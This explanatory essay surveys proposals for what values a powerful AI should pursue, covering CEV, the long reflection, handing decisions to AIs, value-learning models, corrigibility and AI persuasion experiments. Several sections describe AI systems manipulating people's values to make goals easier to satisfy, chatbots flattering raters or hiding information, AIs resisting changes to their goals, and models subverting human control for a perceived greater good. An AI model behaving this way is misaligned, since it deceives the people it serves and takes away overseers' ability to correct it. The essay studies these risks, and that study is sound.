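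People alive today might not look after anyone else. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests approving or rejecting the result as a whole according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result were rejected, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If that were also rejected, the AI would shut down. This might protect digital minds, but it would give the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

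A small minority can cause trouble as well. Suppose the extrapolated people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, the AI picks one of them at random to decide everything. Suppose also that 1% of them want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is worth −100 to the others, and that they can expect at most +1 from any other dictator. Their expected value if bargaining fails is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

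Since this is below zero, the majority would do better to give the 1% everything they asked for in exchange for not creating the hell. In a 2023 note added to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agreed that it ruled out starting from such a lottery.

If digital minds had votes, fast copying would distort the count, as it would with Jefferson's expiring laws. If one mind copied itself every hour and each copy did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 hours. The AI could treat identical copies as one voter, but they would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences, and someone would have to decide when they counted as separate voters. It could instead count only the people alive at the start, but then later minds would matter only as much as those people wanted them to.

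### Extrapolating once or repeatedly

The conflict is therefore now over which people's wishes to extrapolate, rather than which values to fix. McCabe also asks whether to extrapolate once or repeatedly. The CEV paper describes rounds in which one version of the process writes the next, but humanity's first extrapolation would determine whether actual people are consulted again. The table shows what would happen under each choice, assuming that most people today would, after extrapolation, oppose murder and support freedom.

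| When the AI extrapolates | Murder-lovers | Descendants who gave up freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the change | It opposes murder from then on | It defends freedom, unless it predicted that people would come to reject it |
| Once, after the change | It supports killing willing victims from then on | It supports the group's authority, even if later generations want freedom back |
| Repeatedly | It opposes murder until its first extrapolation after the tampering | It follows each generation in turn |
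| Repeatedly, ignoring changes caused by tampering | It goes on opposing murder | It follows each generation, unless their upbringing counts as tampering |

An AI that extrapolates human values only once still ends up with fixed values. They may be wiser than people's opinions at the start, but later people's experiences can't change them. Repeating the process avoids this, but it lets anyone who can change people's values between rounds control the next result. The AI itself could do this, and might have a motive to, as in the case of the programmer who was made to want iron.

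Disregarding changes caused by tampering seems to give the best answers in both cases. But prior consent, reasons and later approval were only evidence for or against a change, and here the AI would need a rule that settles every case. If the rule were too strict, the AI would dismiss real moral growth as tampering, and the people whose growth it dismissed would have no say in the next round.

### When people reject what the AI predicts

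Actual people might also disagree with the AI about what they would want. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred hears a human friend's argument and still refuses, the friend should accept his refusal, because people are too bad at working out what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought different rules applied to a superintelligence. CEV would give some weight to people's present decisions, but a prediction that they would later be horrified could outweigh those decisions. He expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

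The AI would use its own extrapolation to judge whether the descendants' values matched what reflection would produce. Suppose it predicts that they would return to valuing freedom if they reflected for another century, but they have already reflected for generations and disagree. The AI could conclude that its prediction is wrong or that they are not yet ready to vote. If it always drew the second conclusion, nothing they said could count against its prediction.

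Conversely, an AI that ran CEV today might predict that people would eventually reflect and stop valuing freedom, and so take it from people who still love it. Yudkowsky's higher standard for actively steering the future gives them some protection, especially if nobody alive could understand the reasons for the change.

Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority for CEV, and wrote that he would have no duty to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He also thought it should help people quietly, without arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. This would avoid influencing people's thinking, but it would make it hard for them to show the AI where it had gone wrong.

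One safeguard is to have someone inspect the predicted outcome before the AI starts and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge, but he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. In 1800, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge from that time who saw America in 2000 might have said no. The judge is no safeguard if they accept any outcome, but rejecting everything shocking would preserve the values of the day.

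### Would reflection lead to one answer?

CEV can guide an AI only if people's extrapolated wishes agree about something important. It also has to lead to an outcome that people could accept. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) describes how his own extrapolation might go wrong. He begins by wanting to care more about other people. His second self cares equally about all humans and more about animals, and his third cares equally about every sentient creature. Nobody can say exactly where sentience begins, so the fourth cares about all living things. The boundary of life is also unclear, so the fifth cares about everything worthwhile, such as art. The sixth finds beauty in everything, so it values everything. The seventh notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and decides to wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

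Each Armstrong approves of becoming the next, but the first would be appalled by the last. Armstrong concluded that his initial values should prevail in any large conflict. Yudkowsky replied that he would show this sequence to the AI as an example of how CEV should not work. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer asks the AI to make him a little smarter so that he can answer, and the AI asks for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

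Armstrong's readers tried to find a rule. One suggested that the first Armstrong should have to approve each later version. Another pointed out that if an AI could never give people values they now find objectionable, committed racists would stay racist. A third was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women would want them next. None of the rules they proposed would clearly stop the seventh Armstrong without also stopping some real moral progress.

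The outcome of reflection depends on the route people take as well as the number of steps. One commenter thought that a hundred heartwarming stories might make them care more about others, and a hundred stories about people treating each other badly might make them care less. No human brain can hold everything the AI knows, so the AI has to choose what to tell people and in what order. Even someone's mood when they first hear an argument may affect whether they trust it, and they may build many later conclusions on that first reaction.

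An AI carrying out CEV would also have to predict whole societies, because CEV depends on what people would want if they had grown up further together. In a chaotic system such as a culture, small errors in a prediction tend to grow exponentially. Suppose they double every ten years. A prediction that starts out accurate to one part in a million becomes worthless after about 200 years, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would add only another century. The AI would also have to predict its own discoveries and those of other AIs, which would take almost as long as making them. It might still estimate a range of likely cultures, just as scientists can predict a climate without predicting the weather on a given day. But that range could include both free and unfree societies.

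Yudkowsky expected some of this. He wanted the AI to leave options open where it could not predict what people would decide, and to shut down safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. Arbital adds that if a procedure can't find even a shared wish not to be turned into paperclips, the fault probably lies with the procedure. A defender of this approach can also accept that reflection could end in many different places. If people would love most of the worlds it might lead to, it may not matter much which one they get.

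These replies work well where nearly every path of reflection agrees, for example that an AI should prevent extinction or famine. They help much less with the simulation or the descendants, because people's views about such lives depend heavily on their own history. A cautious CEV might do nothing in either case. That would spare the descendants from an AI that overrides them but would not protect their children from the group. Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation, so we can only guess how much agreement it would find.

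### A long reflection by actual people

People could do the reflecting themselves, so that no AI has to predict the result. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make its own destruction very unlikely, then take as long as it needs to work out which future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He called this second stage the long reflection. MacAskill presented it as an ideal in *What We Owe the Future*.

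Real people can complain during this process, go back to an argument they heard too early, or ask to hear the other side again. The result may still depend on accidents, but nobody has to forecast it. The ban on irreversible acts would also stop the murder-lovers from killing one another while they reflected, without any ruling on whose values were right. But if everyone already loved murder when the reflection began, they might still approve of it at the end. The descendants have already carried out something like a long reflection. Anyone who supports long reflection therefore has a reason to respect their conclusion, but no reason to let them bind their children to it.

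Before the reflection began, its founders would have to decide which irreversible events to prevent, since death from old age and a childhood spent in one culture are both irreversible. They would also have to decide who takes part, whether AIs may try to persuade the participants, and how the reflection ends. If a simple majority could end it, impatient people might do so early. Somebody would also have to stop settlers from leaving for other stars, perhaps for centuries, and Hanson's warning about a central power strong enough to regulate competition would apply to whoever did this. An AI could enforce the ban, but it would then hold fixed values about what people must not do during the reflection.

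### Handing the decisions to AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) instead proposes letting AIs both do the reflecting and make most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is a blogger's pseudonym, and he wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people and much better and faster at making decisions. It adds that people might ignore good advice. For example, most would probably carry on as before if AIs told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. The essay compares a human veto over such AIs to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

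The blogger guesses that a world organised around a compromise between reasonable values would have less than 10% of the value of one organised around the right values. He or she also guesses that an unguided world would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the best. If these guesses are right, almost any downside of a handoff looks small by comparison.

To qualify for the handoff, the AIs would have to show that they were not scheming, keep reasonably stable preferences, remain willing to revise their values for good reasons, and do well at less important tasks such as running a company. Professional philosophers might help judge whether the AIs were good at philosophy. If the handoff came early, a legal process should ideally let humans take power back.

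The AIs would then follow the moral truth, if there is one. If there isn't, they would seek a compromise between the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would become total utilitarians, that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. This fallback is close to CEV, so the AIs would again have to decide whose reflection counts and what to do when it could lead to several different conclusions.

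Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this takes power from humans by arguing that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, and that keeping humans in charge would exclude far more minds. Giving digital minds political rights would fit the liberal tradition and eventually let them make nearly all the decisions. Humans could keep control of the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. But whoever designs digital voters can also choose what they vote for, as C. S. Lewis's Conditioners would have done. The essay suggests strict rules on who may build AIs, and perhaps requiring systems from several companies to agree before they receive power, but systems with similar training could still share a mistake.

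The chess comparison has a weakness too. Everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess and can see who has won, but philosophers disagree about ethics and have no comparable way to tell who is right. The essay proposes asking the AIs whether a conclusion is objectively true, once people have good evidence that the AIs are skilled at philosophy. But an AI that argued brilliantly for a mistaken conclusion might meet that standard. The essay also points out that human values will drift anyway unless someone locks them in, so the future would become unfamiliar even without the handoff. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects present values to survive on their own. But it supports the handoff only if the AIs' reflection is more likely than ordinary drift to end somewhere good. Armstrong's seven selves were also reflecting, so reflection alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

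Before any handoff, people would have to decide what counts as good philosophy, which AIs qualify, how to divide the seats in the parliament, and whether to obey a moral truth that horrifies nearly everyone. They would also have to decide how long humans would keep the right to take power back. If the AIs concluded that the descendants were wrong to give up freedom, the descendants could refuse to comply only while they still had that right. The essay favours a handoff partly because AIs would make decisions that people oppose, but those are the decisions people would be most likely to reverse by taking power back.

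## Value learning when the values can change

CEV and the handoff to AIs are still only proposals. The systems people use today learn what to do from examples, clicks and ratings, and they affect the people who supply this data. Value learning would extend this method to powerful AI, which would infer what people value instead of working from a written list of goals. An AI that kept learning could follow people's values as they changed instead of holding to fixed ones, but it might also determine how they changed.

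An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to keep it, because it can judge a change only by that goal. If it wants to protect forests and someone offers to make it care about deserts instead, it will predict that its later self would protect fewer forests, and count that as a loss. For the same reason, a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing.

An AI told to serve whatever people value has a different incentive. Without changing its goal, it can make the goal easier to achieve by changing what people value, as Yudkowsky's "do what I want" AI did when it made its programmer love iron.

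### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts step by step. It has four parts:

- *S*, the set of states the world can be in
- *A*, the set of actions the AI can take
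- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for that step

The AI follows a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

In this standard model, the reward function *R* never changes. Carroll and colleagues added the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach under some policy. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can be good under one θ and bad under another. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) because an action can change both the world and the person who judges it. The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

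A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy earns a higher expected total when R_θ scores every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ, everyone the person might become agrees on what the AI should do. If no such policy exists, the problem is normatively ambiguous. The murder case is ambiguous because people want opposite things from the AI before and after the tampering. Treating θ as one more feature of the world would turn the problem back into an ordinary decision process, but someone would still have to choose whose judgement determines the reward.

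### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a man called Bob (not Carlsmith's Bob) uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores being shown them at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he comes to believe it, while influenced Bob wants it always to do so, even if he stops believing.

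Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's state at that step, and that natural Bob scores doing nothing at 0. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every one of *H* steps, it loses 100 on the first and gains 100 on each of the others:

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

This is positive whenever *H* is greater than 2, and over ten steps it comes to 800. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this scoring method, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

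The AI could instead score every step by what Bob wanted in his initial state. If he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone, as he would want. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. If he then recovers by chance and asks it to stop, it will show him more conspiracy theories to change him back, because it still scores its actions by what he wanted at the start. Retraining it on his latest opinions may not help, since Bob, once influenced, would ask to stay as he is.

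Most people feel that natural Bob should decide, but you can't tell why from the scores. Suppose the AI nags a man to exercise, which he hates until he gets fit and then loves. The scores could be exactly the same, yet many people would side with the influenced man. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be derived from the mathematics. In the model, a man who learns accurate history and a man whose brain the Dark Lords edit are also treated alike, as people who move from one θ to another. Someone has to decide which changes are legitimate before the AI starts calculating.

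### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment. In the table, "inaction" means a policy of always doing nothing.

| Notion | Whose judgement scores each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
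| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would probably have been under inaction | Gives up improvements that the AI could help with |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with the AI ignoring all later steps | Permits quick influence and limits what the AI can do |
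| Privileged reward | One chosen cognitive state, such as an ideal one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is worse for Bob than real-time reward. Under final reward, the AI should show him conspiracy theories even if it acts only once, because Bob judges the result after seeing them, when he will be glad he did. The paper likens final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. A chatbot can do well under this training by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

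An AI that uses initial reward scores everything by a person's original values, so it gains nothing by changing them, but it may still do so as a side effect. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy. An AI that scores everything by this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, which he now rates at −10 a step, but the AI goes on encouraging him. The descendants who gave up freedom could be in Derek's position if an AI forced them to live by their ancestors' ideals.

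Two other notions depend on what would have happened without the AI. Natural shifts reward allows for values that change, but judges the AI only by the values people would have reached on their own. It can still push Derek into poetry if he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding any policy that changes how likely each path of value development is. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

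A short horizon gives the AI less time to benefit from changing people, but it can also leave out later harms. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it. A long horizon gives small gains time to outweigh a large initial loss. Suppose that leaving people alone earns 5 points a day, while changing them loses 1,000 points at first and then earns 6 points a day. The change makes up for the initial loss after 1,000 days. Carroll and colleagues proved that, for simple one-way changes, influence is optimal under real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon if people's long-run average reward would be higher after the change. An AI that plans for millions of years would therefore have a reason to change people even if the new values were only slightly easier to satisfy.

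Privileged reward works well if the AI's makers choose a good state to privilege. The paper puts coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in this category, with an extrapolated state as the chosen one. Even if the makers choose well, the AI might move people away from the chosen state, as it does with Derek.

ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if, under every θ in Θ, its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction. Among such policies, the AI must pick one for which no alternative does better under some θ without doing worse under another. The AI may influence people, but only in ways that every person they could become would accept.

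This rule is a problem because Θ includes people who will never exist. If the AI could make someone love murder, that possible person can veto its actions now. The AI couldn't take a knife from a killer if someone in a reachable state would prefer that it did nothing. A more powerful AI can bring about more states, so a superintelligence that could make people want almost anything might have to leave them entirely alone. The AI would also need to know what counts as "doing nothing", since switching itself off would hardly be neutral if it already ran the hospitals and the food supply.

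Carroll and colleagues use deliberately tiny examples and assume that the AI knows every θ and how each one changes. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the disagreement remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wish counts, and an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

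### Limits on how far an AI may change people

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) agree that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They start from the view that people's preferences are always shaped by contact with tools, institutions and one another, so an AI can't avoid helping to shape them. Their model separates a person's beliefs from their preferences and divides the preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. The AI tries to improve people's wellbeing within five limits on how it may change them.

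Under one limit, epistemic integrity, the AI must not increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences. This would stop an AI from telling the murder-lovers that the dead suffer forever. It doesn't cover moral disagreement, so the AI couldn't call the descendants' view of freedom an error. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's layers, such as when someone works so hard to support their family that they never see them. This does little to stop a determined AI, because a person who wholeheartedly loves murder may have no inner conflict.

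Reflective endorsement requires that people not look back on what happened with too much regret. Like final reward, it relies on the influenced person's judgment, so the murder-lovers would pass.

Bounded influence is meant to prevent such large changes. It compares people's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the gap at each step and the total over time. The effect depends on the baseline. If the baseline is minimal intervention after the Dark Lords have struck, the cap protects people's love of murder, because curing them would be a large change. Kanwal and Tran concede that such a baseline is inadequate where people's existing path includes discrimination, addiction or violence. The cap also applies only over a chosen period. If each generation gets a new baseline and allowance, an AI could change human preferences enormously through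 small steps.

The paper gives no formula for the remaining limit, empowerment under uncertainty. Under this limit, an AI that is unsure what people want should keep their options open, including their ability to change their beliefs and values. This limit comes closest to protecting future minds, although it weakens as the AI becomes more confident. The paper leaves others to settle the layers, the measures of distance, the size of each limit and the baseline, and it reports no test of the framework.

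Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that part of the problem is how such models represent people. A ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons for them, so the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift in taste. They want "thick models of value", which would record what people's values are for and how those values support one another. A new value could then count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. For instance, when honesty and tact conflict, a broader value such as respect might explain when each should come first.

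This would help an AI tell the descendants from the murder-lovers. The descendants could explain what they thought was wrong with their old view of freedom, while the Dark Lords offered no reasons. But clever murder-lovers could make up reasons afterwards, and the AI would have to judge whether those reasons were good. Edelman and colleagues want to restrict the form that values take, as a grammar does, without choosing their content. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. Some of the definitions they discuss count only criteria that are part of living well. Under such a definition, whoever decides what living well includes could rule out a value before hearing the case for it.

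### Learning that the AI cannot steer

An AI's makers might worry less about changes in people if the AI couldn't benefit from those changes. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied AIs that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. They compared such an AI to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. In their example, success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1.

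If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if, after any sequence of actions and observations, the expected final reward function is the same whatever the AI does next.

Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child now has a 50% chance of each career whomever it asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, its choice of parent still decides its career. A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the AI can discover but can't alter. In symbols:

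P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*, ξ).

Here *h* is everything the AI has done and seen, ρ is the learning process and ξ is the AI's initial belief about which environment it is in. Each μ is a possible environment, and η gives the probability of each reward function *R* in that environment. Under this equation, experience can change the AI's goal only by changing its beliefs about which environment it is in. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if its parents are certain to agree, because asking either of them reveals their shared answer.

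Riggable learning can make an AI act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point under both careers by asking the mother. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get as a doctor. But both a banker and a doctor would rather have avoided that loss.

The researchers also trained simple software agents on a small grid where money, a stethoscope and the two parents each occupied a different square. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this, but until it asked, it counted each career as half its goal. So it avoided both parents and went to the money, scoring 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the goal they would have given it. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process picked up the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A powerful AI with the first agent's flaw might avoid asking the descendants what they want because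 it can already guess the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the remedy with an envelope. An AI told to follow the instructions that someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't influence them. If it must follow whatever is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the instructions itself. But its makers could tell it to follow the instructions people would have written if the AI had never been switched on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what people would have written.

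The condition leaves two large questions about future minds unanswered. One is which fact the AI should discover. An AI that runs the world would influence the wishes of the people who grow up in it, so their actual answers can't simply set its goal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process humans can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that people would therefore have to settle much of it rigorously in advance. Those people would have power over everyone who comes later.

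The other question is what the AI may do to people once it has its goal. Suppose its makers permanently fix the goal of satisfying whatever people want at the time. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, because nothing the AI does can change that goal, but the AI still has a strong incentive to make people want iron.

### Whose values should go in the envelope?

One option is for the AI to learn from a snapshot of human values taken just before superintelligence. It could study surveys, books, videos and most of the internet, and it couldn't alter what people had already said. But those people would have known little about copying minds or redesigning human nature, so their views on these would be guesses. A snapshot also keeps their moral mistakes, unless the AI is free to correct them.

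Instead, the AI could use the values people would have if AI had never existed, much as in natural shifts reward. These people are hypothetical, so nobody can survey them. The AI would also have to imagine why they had no AI. If they had banned it, they were probably more cautious than real people are. A world where AI existed but had no effect hardly makes sense, since even chess programs have changed how people think about chess. And as the real world moved further from the imaginary one, digital minds would still be governed by the judgement of people who had never encountered a digital mind.

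A long-run average would let real people's values count, but changes in them would take effect slowly. If the AI averaged over the past 100 years and everyone suddenly adopted a new value, that value would have half the weight after 50 years and all of it after 100. This protects well against fashions and sudden tampering. If the Dark Lords had struck last week, the AI's standard would barely have changed. But the average would eventually favour murder, and a patient AI could still steer it. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would be steadier, but people alive today would then have only about one-fourteenth of the weight, and many of the rest accepted slavery.

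The makers could also add a penalty for moving away from earlier values. The AI would maximise *V* − λ*D*, where *V* is how well a future satisfies the people in it, *D* is how far their values are from the earlier ones and λ is the weight of the penalty. To measure *D*, the AI might compare the two sets of values on a long list of moral questions and give the important ones more weight. Suppose that letting the descendants give up freedom has a *V* of 100 and a *D* of 30, while steering them back to freedom has a *V* of 80 and a *D* of 0. The AI steers them back if

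80 > 100 − 30λ,

which is true when λ is above two-thirds. A tiny λ achieves almost nothing, a huge one amounts to fixed values, and nothing in the design says where between them to stop. The AI also has no reason to wait until people have changed. It would probably find it easier to influence the descendants' debates from the start, so that they never noticed anyone had overruled them.

A more elaborate compromise would have the AI serve the values people hold at the time, but give less weight to values that come from addiction, trauma or deception. If several options remained, the AI would favour the one that best suits humanity's evolved instincts, such as delight in children and gardens. It would count new values acquired through genetic engineering only if the new genes would let people survive with Stone Age tools at least as well as an evolved species could. It would give no weight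 to values that came from brain implants.

This rule has some odd results. If people edited away the genes behind psychopathy, the AI would have to keep counting what psychopaths would have wanted, because natural selection had kept those genes in the population. But if people edited themselves so that they could dehumanise only enemies who had dehumanised others first, that change could count, because tribes with the trait might do better than tribes without it.

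The compromise gives attractive answers in the three main cases. A desire to be murdered would not have lasted among early humans on the savannah, so the AI would disregard it. The descendants changed their minds through argument and have the same genes as before, so the AI would follow them, and it would let the people in the simulation stay there. But minds that engineers design from scratch have no evolutionary history, so their values would have no weight, even though such minds may one day be the great majority. The ability to survive with stone tools is also a strange source of moral authority. Suspicion of strangers may have helped early humans survive, but few people think that makes it a good value.

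The compromise is based on a fear that genetic engineering and implants could eventually change values almost without limit. Like Armstrong's seven selves, humanity might approve of each small step until nobody cared about anything that people value today. To prevent this, an AI would have to stop some later generation from doing what that generation wants. The rule for when to intervene would have to be part of the AI's basic goal, or people with changed values could remove the rule.

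### Why corrigibility matters

All these designs are most dangerous if the makers get only one attempt. An AI that cares about its goal will resist attempts to replace it, so the first goal given to a superintelligence might also be the last. Value learning helps only with some mistakes. An AI told to serve human values will welcome evidence about what people value, because that helps it achieve this goal, but it will not welcome a change to the goal itself. If its makers later decide that "human" should have included digital minds, it may treat the correction as an attack on the people it serves.

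A corrigible AI lets its makers correct or replace its goals. The makers of such an AI could try a snapshot of values, see what went wrong and revise the snapshot. They could also start with a guess for λ. But making an AI corrigible is hard. One idea is to balance its rewards so that it neither gains nor loses when someone changes its goal. It then has no reason to resist the change, but it may also have no reason to keep the off switch working.

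Corrigibility also conflicts with uninfluenceable learning. If people can change the AI's goal at any time, the AI may gain by influencing them. If they can't, it has nothing to gain that way, but their successors have to live with the original choice. A corrigible AI therefore needs some further reason not to manipulate its correctors, such as a strong commitment to honesty.

Corrigibility also leaves open who corrects the AI. An AI that obeyed the ancestors would lock in freedom, and one that obeyed the murder-lovers would help them kill. A dictator with a perfectly corrigible AI could lock in whatever he liked. The correctors' values will change too, so we would still have to decide which generation's judgement counts.

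### What AI developers have published

Some developers have published documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document for its Claude models is *Claude's constitution*. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith, whose arguments about the Conditioners appear above, wrote significant parts. According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic released the full text on 21 January 2026.

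In the constitution, Anthropic accepts that humanity will get some things wrong in the transition to powerful AI, but insists on the need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". As The Decoder reported, the constitution tells Claude to put safety, which means not undermining human oversight, before ethics during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic sets this priority because today's models may have flawed beliefs or values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct them. It does not claim that safety matters more than ethics in the end.

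This priority on human oversight is nearly the opposite of an AI enforcing fixed values. If Claude became convinced that its overseers were making a moral mistake, it could say so, but it should not stop them from correcting Claude. However, the priority is meant only for the current phase, and somebody will have to decide when that phase ends. Human oversight also protects future minds only as well as the overseers do.

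These documents state what developers intend, but a model may behave differently. Anthropic admits in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In an online discussion, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter reported that some acquaintances prefer OpenAI's strategy, which the commenter summed up as making models obey orders. The acquaintances worried that Anthropic gives its models long-term goals, and that a model with such goals might subvert human control for the greater good. A model that cared only about the day's instructions would have less reason to do this. This is an outsider's rough description of OpenAI's approach, but the choice it describes is real. An AI that only follows orders has no values of its own to impose on the descendants, but it also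 wouldn't object if someone ordered it to reshape them.

Edelman and colleagues see the same weakness in the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitutional method. They class both as "values-as-text", because both state values in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. An instruction to be helpful does not settle whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas. Rules about manipulation and pluralism have the same problem. After a long conversation, a model may be unable to tell what a user wanted all along from what it suggested and the user accepted. A moderation system with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming the word.

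## Evidence that AI systems shift or freeze people's values

Researchers have begun to measure how much people change after talking to an AI. Most of their experiments measure factual beliefs or support for policies, and only a few come close to measuring values. Someone can change their mind about a fact or a policy without changing their values.

### Beliefs about facts

The best-known result about factual beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Brief conversations with an AI weakened people's deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026).

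This looks like the kind of influence that philosophers find easiest to defend, since the AI offered arguments that people could check. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Costello and others, which found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. If the same technique can lead people to the truth or away from it, a change of mind is no evidence that the new belief is better.

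### Opinions about policy

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters. According to Tomašev and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether AI could also outperform people who are unusually good at persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation (median length 14 minutes) with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

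The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with the control group.

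| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters before coaching | 8.3 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, those that made more claims were more persuasive. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to suspect their partner of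 making things up.

So the AI probably changed many opinions by changing what people believed about the policies. This method should work less well on people who already know the facts, such as the descendants who studied history for generations before giving up freedom. The experiments offer slight support for this, since the AI's lead over the human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

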